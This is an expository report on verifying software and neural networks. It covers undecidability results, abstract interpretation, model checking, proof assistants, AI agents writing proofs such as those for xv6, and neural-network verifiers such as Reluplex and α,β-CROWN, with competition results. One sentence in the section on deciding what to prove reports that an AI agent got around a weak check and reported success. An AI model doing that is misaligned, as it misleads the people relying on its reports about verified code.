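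Isac and colleagues prove the converse for networks that can combine sigmoid, tanh and ReLU with a less common unit, NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + max(0, x)). An algorithm that could verify all these networks exactly would solve Tarski's problem. Their proof uses the fact that a query can run a unit backwards, by fixing its output and asking for the input. For x between 0 and 1, this makes it possible to compute logarithms:

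σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, or ln(1/2). Inverting the logarithm gives exponentials, and the product of two positive numbers a and b is e^(ln a + ln b). Queries can therefore express equations with multiplication and exponentials. A theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie extends the result to statements that also use "for all".

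The proof needs NLReLU, so it leaves open whether verifying networks that have only sigmoid and tanh units is easier than Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues planned to look for a version without NLReLU. *Verisig* (2018) proves that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights.

Exact equality makes these problems difficult. Consider a network that computes tanh(x) − 2σ(2x) + 1, and the question of whether its output can be at least 0. The output is exactly 0 for every x, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Computing digits can't establish this, since however many we compute, the true value could still be slightly negative. An algorithm for all networks would have to recognise every such case of exact equality.

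Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that this is possible if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. This conjecture from number theory implies, roughly, that exponentials satisfy only the polynomial equations that follow from basic algebraic laws. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof based on a simple set of axioms, but it also assumes the conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) treats only a weak version of the conjecture as proved. Mathematicians generally expect the full version to be true, so exact verification of sigmoid networks is probably decidable.

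Isac and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide the statements in Tarski's question if they can also use sine, another smooth function, and the constants π and ln 2. The sine of x is zero exactly when x is a whole-number multiple of π, so these statements can pick out the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable.

### Allowing a tolerance

A tolerance removes the need to recognise exact equalities. *Verisig* argues that reachability for sigmoid networks becomes decidable if we relax every condition by a small amount δ. The tolerant problem is NP-complete, and Bournez and colleagues prove that six units per layer are enough to make it so. In their version, the verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the target region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable between those distances.

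The proof replaces the ReLUs in the four-number network with smooth units. Four units pass the numbers on almost unchanged. With tanh, for example, tanh(hx)/h is close to x when h is small, so with h = 0.01 an input of 1 becomes about 0.99997. Two more units approximate the ReLU that changes one of the numbers. The result covers the sigmoid, tanh and several functions common in large models, such as GELU and Swish, but not softmax or attention.

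The proof also extends to loops whose step limit is written in unary. Errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but polynomially many digits are enough to control them. If the limit is written in binary, the proof would need exponentially many digits, and the complexity of that case is open.

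## How are programs verified when no general method exists?

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always stops, is always right and accepts any program. Engineers therefore give up one of these properties or write part of the proof themselves. Depending on the choice, the result is false alarms, searches that may never end, years of expert work, or limits on which programs people may write. Since 2025, AI systems have greatly reduced the expert work needed, although people still have to decide what to prove.

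### Accepting false alarms

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Each set is described simply, for example by an interval that includes every value that can occur and perhaps some that can't. If nothing in this larger set violates the property being checked, the program is safe. Otherwise the tool raises an alarm, which may be false.

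Take this loop:

```
x = 0;
while (x < 1000) {
    x = x + 3;
}
assert x == 1002;
```

The assertion holds because x goes through the multiples of 3, and the first one that isn't below 1000 is 1002. An interval analysis computes an interval that contains every value x can have when the program tests the loop's condition. At the first test, the interval is [0, 0]. One round of the loop turns it into [3, 3], and the smallest interval that contains both is [0, 3]. Further rounds give [0, 6], then [0, 9], until the interval stops growing at [0, 1002] after 334 rounds. If the loop's condition depended on an input instead of the number 1000, the interval could grow forever.

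*Widening* avoids this by guessing a larger interval. When a limit moves, the analysis replaces it with infinity, so [0, 3] becomes [0, ∞). It then checks that the loop can't produce a value outside this interval. Only values below 1000 enter the loop, which turns [0, 999] into [3, 1002], and [0, ∞) contains both. The guess is therefore correct for any number of rounds. The analysis can replace each limit only once, so it always stops.

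The check also improves the crude guess. At every test, x is either 0 or somewhere in [3, 1002], so [0, 1002] is enough. The loop ends only when x is at least 1000, which leaves [1000, 1002] and proves that x is at most 1002. But the assertion x == 1002 still causes a false alarm, because the interval also contains 1000 and 1001. To remove the alarm, the tool needs another kind of description, in this case "x is a multiple of 3", which is true at the start and stays true whenever the loop adds 3.

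The best-known success of this method is Astrée, an analyser for C programs that control machines. According to AbsInt, the company that sells it, Astrée proved in 2003 that the primary flight-control software of an Airbus model has no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or out-of-bounds array accesses. It analysed 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on a PC, using 300 megabytes of memory. According to the Astrée project's page, the aircraft was the A340 and the analysis produced no false alarms.

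This precision took a lot of tailoring. Astrée's designers started from a program of the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false and refine the analyser until the alarms disappeared. Delmas and Souyris, engineers at Airbus, add that users must then be able to tune the analysis to each program. On other kinds of C code, Astrée would remain sound but might raise far more alarms. The proof covers only run-time errors, so it doesn't show that the software flies the aircraft correctly.

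### Accepting that the search may never end

An interval analysis fixes its descriptions in advance. *Abstraction refinement* starts with a very crude description and adds facts only when a false alarm shows that it needs them. Microsoft's tool SLAM used this method to check whether Windows device drivers, the programs that operate hardware, follow the rules for calling the operating system. One such rule is that a driver must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. Here is a typical piece of code, which starts without the lock:

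```
do {
    acquire(lock);
    old = n;
    if (request_waiting) {
        release(lock);
        n = n + 1;
    }
} while (n != old);
release(lock);
```

The method works as follows:

1. Track only whether the driver holds the lock, and assume that every condition could be true or false.
2. Look for a path that breaks the rule. Here the tool finds one that acquires the lock, skips the if-statement, goes round the loop and acquires the lock again.
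3. Turn this single path into a formula and pass it to a solver. On this path n still equals old, so the loop would have ended. The path is impossible.
4. Add the fact that ruled it out, "n = old", to what the tool tracks, and go back to step 2.

In the second round, the tool finds that the driver holds the lock at the end of the loop's body exactly when n = old. In that case the loop ends and the driver correctly releases the lock; otherwise the loop repeats and the driver is allowed to acquire it. The rule therefore holds for any number of iterations.

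The search doesn't always end like this. Suppose a loop adds 1 to both x and y, starting from zero, and the rule is that they are equal afterwards. The useful fact is "x = y", but a tool might instead derive "x = 1 and y = 1" from the first impossible path, "x = 2 and y = 2" from the next, and continue forever.

SLAM worked well enough for Microsoft to make it a required check for Windows 7 device drivers. Its second version cut the share of false alarms from 25.7 percent to under 4 percent for one class of drivers, and to under 0.05 percent for another. These drivers are a favourable case because rules about locks and calls usually depend on only a few facts about a program's data.

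Proving that a program stops needs a different kind of fact, a quantity that can't keep falling. In this loop, x and y are whole numbers, and input() returns any whole number:

```
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
    if (input()) { x = x - 1; y = input(); }
    else         { y = y - 1; }
}
```

The starting values don't limit the number of rounds, because the program can replace y with an arbitrarily large number. The loop still always ends, because it can lower x only finitely many times, and it can lower y only finitely many times between one decrease of x and the next.

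Terminator, which Microsoft researchers developed in the 2000s and ran on driver code, builds such arguments one piece at a time. It looks for a stretch of execution over which none of its known quantities falls, finds a new quantity that does, and repeats. It might start with y and add x after finding a round that raises y. The argument has to cover stretches of any length, not just single rounds, because a loop that alternately moves 1 from x to y and back lowers one of them in every round but never stops.

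Bounded model checking explores a program only up to a set limit, so it can miss any error beyond that limit. Microsoft eventually preferred this approach for checking its drivers, and in Windows 8.1 it replaced SLAM with Corral, which works this way.

### How the automatic tools compare

Developers of automatic verifiers compare their tools every year in the competition SV-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers the 15th edition, the largest comparison in the field so far. The Ultimate group reports that its verifier, Ultimate Automizer, won the overall ranking for the fourth year in a row and an award for proving termination. Automizer refines its model of a program by ruling out one impossible path at a time, much as SLAM did, but it generalises each refuted path to a family of paths that are impossible for the same reason.

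No tool is best at everything. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) lists CPAchecker, ESBMC-kind and Symbiotic, in that order, as the best at checking whether C programs can reach an error. For memory safety, the order is Symbiotic, CPAchecker and Automizer. ESBMC-kind is a version of ESBMC that extends bounded checking to loops of any length through *k-induction*. To prove that a rule always holds, it checks the rule for the first k iterations, then tries to prove that whenever the rule has held for k iterations in a row, it also holds for the next.

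A ranking shows which tools are better, but not how much existing software they can handle. The ranking also depends on the kind of code, since CPAchecker and Automizer both solved very few of the neural network tasks from Manino and colleagues.

### Letting people write the proof

The facts that proved the rules in the interval and device-driver examples were *loop invariants*. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the same point in a loop. Many programs need an invariant that no tool is likely to guess, so a person has to supply it. This program adds up the first n odd numbers, where n is any whole number that isn't negative:

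```
i = 0;  s = 0;
while (i < n) {
    i = i + 1;
    s = s + 2*i - 1;
}
assert s == n*n;
```

Bounded checking can confirm the assertion for n up to 10 or 1,000, but never for all n. Intervals don't help either, because they can't relate s to i. The invariant "s = i² and i ≤ n" settles it with three checks:

- **Before the loop,** i and s are both 0, and 0 = 0² and 0 ≤ n.
- **In each round,** suppose that the invariant is true and i < n. The new value of i is i + 1, which is at most n. The new value of s is i² + 2(i + 1) − 1, which equals (i + 1)². So the invariant is true again.
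- **After the loop,** i is at least n because the loop has stopped, and at most n by the invariant. So i = n and s = n².

Each check involves at most one round of the loop, so the proof reduces an unbounded loop to three questions about code without loops. However, the invariant has to be strong enough to pass all three checks. The statement "s = i²" is also true in every round, but by itself it fails the last check because it allows i to be greater than n.

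For larger programs, people write such arguments in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Checking is decidable and usually fast. But no sound proof assistant can have a correctness proof for every correct program. Otherwise we could decide whether a program M halts by alternately running M for one more step and checking one more candidate proof that M runs forever, since eventually either M would halt or we would find a proof.

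The standard example of a large program proof is the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and separates applications from one another). According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified it in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and about twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

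The proof established that the C code always follows a precise description of how the kernel should behave, which is a far stronger result than the absence of run-time errors. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later extended the proof to the compiled machine code and to the kernel's access controls. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed a proof that, on 64-bit ARM processors, the kernel prevents applications from learning information without permission.

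CompCert, an optimising C compiler, provides rare evidence of how useful such a proof is in practice. Its developers proved in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) that compilation preserves a program's meaning, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in software verification. The seL4 website quotes a test of several compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no case in which the 2011 development version of CompCert produced wrong code, and it was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

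### Writing only programs that can be verified

Rice's theorem is about a verifier that has to accept whatever program it gets. Engineers usually choose which programs to write, so they can use a language or a set of rules that excludes the ones a verifier can't handle. Suppose a program runs some other program M and then executes this line:

```
print(1 + "one");
```

In a language with strict types, the compiler rejects the whole program because one line adds text to a number. Whether the error would ever occur depends on whether M halts, which is undecidable in general. The compiler doesn't have to determine this, because it rejects the program even if M runs forever and the line is never reached. Whether a program follows the type rules depends on its text rather than its behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

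Stricter language rules can guarantee more. If a language forbids recursion and fixes each loop's number of iterations before the loop starts, every program in it halts. Rust's type rules prevent most kinds of memory misuse, except in code that the programmer marks as unsafe.

With *contracts*, a verifier can check a large program in parts. A contract specifies what a function requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. For the loop above, it could be "requires n ≥ 0, returns n²". The verifier checks the function's code against this contract once. When it checks other functions that call this one, it uses only the contract, so it doesn't have to analyze the loop again. SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada, combines contracts with rules about what code may do.

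Every such restriction excludes some harmless programs, however good the checker is. Suppose a checker accepts only programs that halt on every input, and let P1, P2, P3 and so on be the accepted programs that take a whole number and return a whole number. A program that, on input n, runs Pn on n and adds 1 to the result always halts, because Pn does. But it differs from each Pn on input n, so the checker doesn't accept it or any other program that computes the same function.

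Engineers usually lose little by giving up generality, which makes it the most important of these answers to Rice's theorem. The other methods take a program as it is and sometimes fail on it, but a programmer who is free to change the program can avoid the failure. People normally have a reason to believe that a loop they write works, and that reason is often close to an invariant. If the verifier can't prove the loop correct, they can write it more simply. Nobody needs the programs in the proof of Rice's theorem, which first run an arbitrary program M and do something useful only if M halts.

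Software that runs arbitrary programs, such as an operating system, can be proved safe without predicting what those programs will do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove that a user program can't corrupt the xv6 kernel, whatever instructions the program contains. Their invariant lists everything that user code can touch, and they show that any instruction either preserves the invariant or returns control to the kernel, so they don't need to determine whether a particular user program halts.

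Existing software is harder to verify because most of it follows no such rules. The designers of seL4 structured it to make verification tractable, but rewriting decades of other code in the same way, or writing proofs for it by hand, would be expensive.

### What AI systems have changed

AI systems can now write most of these proofs. A proof assistant checks each proof, so an AI system's mistakes may waste time but can't make a false statement pass as proved, assuming the proof assistant is sound. The AI system is still not guaranteed to find a proof.

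Language models had mixed success at writing proofs in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of the coding agent Claude Code that could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". For *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in the proof assistant Lean. The sets of problems differed, but part of the gap probably comes from the tools. Dafny and Verus leave most proof steps to a solver, so the model mainly has to supply invariants and contracts, whereas in Lean it must write much more of the proof. On the easier task of verifying Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent within a year.

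By July 2026, the coding agent Claude Code had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). The agent was given one lemma at a time. Whenever the proof assistant rejected a proof, the agent got the error message and tried again, up to thirty times. Earlier systems had proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems in their own, mostly easier, benchmarks. Iris is public, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs during training. People had also already chosen the lemmas and put them in a workable order, which is a large part of the work.

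*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested what happens without that preparation. The benchmark has 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications, translated from other languages so that no Lean proofs were available to copy. Agents had 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs. The best configuration, with GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The missing specifications in a project often depended on the same few invariants, which the agent hadn't found. The other runs proved about 84 percent of the specifications that needed no supporting lemmas, but only about 51 percent of those that needed a chain of four or more. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

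Some agents in Vero also rediscovered the advantage of choosing which program to verify. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a slower but simpler one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code.

The clearest evidence about cost is the proof of xv6, a teaching kernel that is about as large as the verified part of seL4 and was not designed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had Claude write the proofs and spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud machines.

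| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, by hand | 1.6 million lines, written by agents or generated by tools |
| Lines of proof per line of code | about 27 | about 240 |
| Time | about 25 person-years | 102 days, two researchers |

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, 102 days come to less than seven person-months. The comparison isn't exact because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, the boot code and the compiled binary, but it doesn't show that programs keep making progress or that one process can't spy on another. The two researchers could also build on Iris and an existing formal model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to develop many of its tools. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

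Maintaining proofs also takes less work than it used to. Any change to the source code of xv6 moves addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs to a new version 26 times, and a typical update took an agent 35 minutes, with two human prompts.

The agents were much worse at choosing invariants and abstractions. For the file system, they reasoned about individual bytes on the disk until the researchers made them define files and directories as separate concepts. Several times, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. *Vero* found the same weakness. This is also the hard part in theory, since checking an invariant is routine but no algorithm can find one for every program.

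In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extended the approach to 123 existing open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes can cause a crash. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The inability to verify code that wasn't written for verification therefore looks less permanent, at least for memory errors. However, absence of crashes is a much weaker property than correctness, and proving it doesn't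 require a detailed description of what each library should do.

### Deciding what to prove

A checked proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it can miss defects that the specification doesn't rule out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, describes several defects that proof missed. One encoder was correct for only one of its parameter settings, and a key derivation with swapped parts passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

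Something similar happened with xv6. At one point the agents had proved that the file system survives crashes, but the theorem assumed that every restart begins with a fresh disk, so it didn't cover the files that were on the disk when the system crashed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

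Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Less of the rest now has to be taken on trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified checkers for the answers of SAT and SMT solvers, so Verus users no longer have to trust its solver for the Rust code that was tested. But someone still has to read the final theorem and decide whether it states what was intended. For the main theorem about xv6, this involves 630 definitions in 4,627 lines, about 70 percent of the length of the kernel, excluding the model of the processor.

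## What do network verifiers take from program verification, and how far does it get them?

Network verifiers take interval analysis, SMT solving and case splitting from program verification. In the 2026 network verification competition, the best tool used methods developed from these to settle 94 percent of the queries, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. But nobody can attach invariants or contracts to a trained network as they would to a program, because the network's intermediate values have no known meaning. People can instead train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it considerably less accurate.

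### From intervals to bound propagation

*Bound propagation* applies interval analysis to the units of a network, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, we take the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. Applying max(0, z) to both limits of the sum gives the range of the ReLU's output. Since a network has no loops, one pass through the layers is enough, and the analysis doesn't need widening.

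In the earlier three-input network, g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|, each of the six ReLUs receives a difference between −1 and 1, so each outputs between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals shows that g is at most 6. This is correct, but far above the true maximum of 2 and too loose to prove the rule that g is at most 2.5. The interval bound is loose because it counts both max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1) as 1, although one of them is always zero.

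The *triangle relaxation* preserves some of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Suppose that bound propagation has placed the input z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Wong (2022), in *Verification*, describes how to replace h = max(0, z) with three linear conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last condition keeps the output on or below the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. Together, the conditions enclose a triangle that contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce and some it cannot. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is *stable*, meaning always active or always inactive, and needs no approximation.

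In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so each ReLU outputs at most (z + 1)/2. For the pair that computes |x1 − x2|, the upper limits add up to

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The three pairs together give g ≤ 3. The relaxation can't give a tighter bound, because it allows all six ReLUs to output 1/2 when the three inputs are equal.

Solving a linear program for a large network is slow, so most tools use a faster method that two groups developed independently as CROWN and DeepPoly. It keeps the upper line but only one lower line, h ≥ λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. It works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value on a box is easy to find. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to get the best bound. For g, both versions give 3, because all six ReLUs have positive weights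 in the output and only the upper lines matter.

These bounds are one-sided. An upper bound of 2.4 would prove that g is at most 2.5, but an upper bound of 3 leaves the question open, so a tool that uses only bounds has to answer "unknown".

### What relaxing one ReLU at a time cannot achieve

Rewriting the network doesn't always help. The first network in this report computes the larger of two inputs as max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, intervals give an upper limit of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 3/2, but the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle relaxation can't give exact limits on every box of inputs, whichever finite ReLU network computes the function. The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU, so no other method that relaxes ReLUs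 one by one can do it either.

The exact answer is still easy to find by running the network at the top corner of the box, because raising an input never lowers the output.

Describing several ReLUs together gives tighter bounds, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even the most precise relaxation of this kind is incomplete if it treats one layer at a time, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. For example, let h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and let later layers compute the smaller of h1 and h2. The output is always 0. But a convex description that includes (h1, h2) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also include their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), where the output would be 1/2. Multiplying the output by 1,000 increases the error to 500.

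These theorems concern exact bounds. For approximate bounds, Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and even plain intervals bound its outputs to within that error. That network may be very large, and training may never produce it.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues started from SMT solving. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, which keeps a value for each variable, temporarily lets some values violate their limits, and repairs them one by one. Reluplex also temporarily lets h differ from max(0, z) and repairs that the same way.

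In their example, a network computes z1 = x, z2 = −x and y = h1 + h2, where x is between 0 and 1. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, and the solver proceeds as follows:

1. y is too small, so it becomes 0.5.
2. The equation y = h1 + h2 now fails, so h1 becomes 0.5.
3. h1 no longer equals max(0, z1), so z1 becomes 0.5.
4. The equation z1 = x requires x = 0.5, and z2 = −x then requires z2 = −0.5.
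5. h2 is still 0, which is correct for a negative z2. Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is a witness.

The solver never had to choose whether a ReLU was active, because it makes that choice only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it goes, which often settles more ReLUs without a choice. If the bounds contradict each other, the solver identifies which earlier choice caused the contradiction. After eight nested choices, for example, it may trace the contradiction to the fifth and undo the last three at once. SAT solvers use the same technique.

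Reluplex did much better than general-purpose tools on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks. Every query had a witness, and Reluplex found all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 found none within four hours per query, two other SMT solvers found two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi found three.

The proofs took longer. For the two rules about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex averaged about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network on one, and about 5 minutes and 570 splits on the other. For a rule about distant, slower intruders, it needed 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits per network where it finished, still far fewer splits than the 2^300 possible activation patterns. Whenever Reluplex finished, it returned a proof or a counterexample, though rounding errors could have affected the results.

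### Branch and bound

Most current tools combine fast bounds with splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. The tool first computes a bound for the whole query. If that bound doesn't prove the query safe, the tool splits the query into two cases, usually by assuming that one ReLU is active in one case and inactive in the other, and computes a new bound for each. It discards the cases proved safe and keeps splitting the others. A program verifier does something similar when it considers both outcomes of an if-statement.

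For g, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles two ReLUs at once, because x2 − x1 has the opposite sign. If x1 ≥ x2, the search goes like this:

- The first absolute value is now exactly x1 − x2, and the triangle relaxation still gives at most 1 for each of the others. The bound is (x1 − x2) + 1 + 1, which can still reach 3.
- If x2 ≥ x3 as well, the bound becomes (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x3) + 1 = x1 − x3 + 1. This is at most 2, so the case is finished.
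- If x3 ≥ x2 instead, the bound is (x1 − x2) + (x3 − x2) + 1, which can still reach 3. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x3 gives 2(x1 − x2) in one case and 2(x3 − x2) in the other. Both are at most 2.

The half with x2 ≥ x1 works the same way. Five splits produce six final cases and prove that g is at most 2, which also proves the rule.

| Method | Upper limit proved for g | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 6 | 1 |
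| Triangle relaxation | 3 | 1 |
| Triangle relaxation with splitting | 2 | 6 |
| Every activation pattern | 2 | 64 |

Splitting helps only where the bounds are loose. In the MaxCut networks that Soltanalian describes, of which g is the smallest interesting example, the upper bound from the triangle relaxation always equals the number of edges in the graph. For a tree with 150 edges, that bound is the exact maximum, so the verifier needs no splits. For other graphs, the maximum can be close to half the number of edges, and the verifier may have to check a huge number of cases.

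The most successful tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, avoids solving a linear program for each case. Suppose a case assumes z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding β·z to a function can't lower it anywhere in that case, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the function. The tool adjusts β to make this bound as low as possible. For example, x3 − x1 can be as large as 1 on the whole box. In the case x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3, we can add (x1 − x2) and (x2 − x3), both with β = 1. The sum is 0, so x3 − x1 is at most 0 in this case, which proves that max(0, x3 − x1) is inactive. These calculations are matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

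### How many queries can current tools settle?

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs network verifiers on the same queries, using rented machines of similar cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 queries.

The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 queries in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. The tool settled 3,164 queries, or 94 percent, answering "safe" on 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came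 second with 3,108.

The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits. The limits ranged from 20 seconds per query for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows five of the benchmarks. The last column is for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds but never splits.

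| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | α,β-CROWN: safe | α,β-CROWN: counterexample | SuperSimple: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 31 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

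Over all benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 544 queries safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This gap overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and solved nothing on eight benchmarks. Bounds alone were almost always enough for malware detection but proved fewer than half of the safe aircraft queries. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove.

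Performance on the aircraft benchmark has also improved since 2017. Three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. Both the algorithms and the hardware have improved, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

The 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 variables, closely resemble those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The software verifier ESBMC had failed on networks with 13 or more variables, although it also had to account for rounding. But a modern SAT solver can easily solve random formulas with 100 variables, so this result doesn't show that network verifiers can handle hard instances of 3-SAT.

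A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. It solved 38 of 60 queries about much smaller image classifiers, though these were chosen to include many that had already taken it a long time. No tool proved safety for any of the 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

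The 94 percent depends on which queries the proposers chose, and the tool developers could tune their settings for the benchmarks, so it is not an estimate for networks in general.

### Are all the "safe" answers proofs?

Some "safe" answers in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound. For some larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In both editions, the organisers count a "safe" answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, rather than settling disagreements by majority vote.

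Under this rule, an error goes undetected if nobody finds the counterexample. In a benchmark with two small vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "safe" on all 200 queries, while the next best tool did so on 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with counterexamples in advance, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

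The organisers marked at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools in 2026 as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate accounted for 955 of the 1,135 such answers, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, in a benchmark with counterexamples that the designers had hidden from standard attacks. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others had none.

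Rounding makes it harder to say what counts as an error. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice. When a counterexample had to break the rule exactly, the tools gave 62 wrong answers in total. With a tolerance of one millionth, the tools gave 495, including 437 from SobolBox. The tolerance made some correct proofs look like errors, because a query without an exact counterexample can have an approximate one.

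In 2026, only an exact counterexample could show that another tool's "safe" answer was wrong. A tool still earned points for finding a near miss, an input whose output came within 0.0001 of violating the property being checked.

The competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program can check, the way a proof assistant checks proofs about software. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

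### Spreading the work over several GPUs

For very wide networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and bound propagation has to store other large matrices too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to divide this storage among GPUs, and tested both methods on two GPUs.

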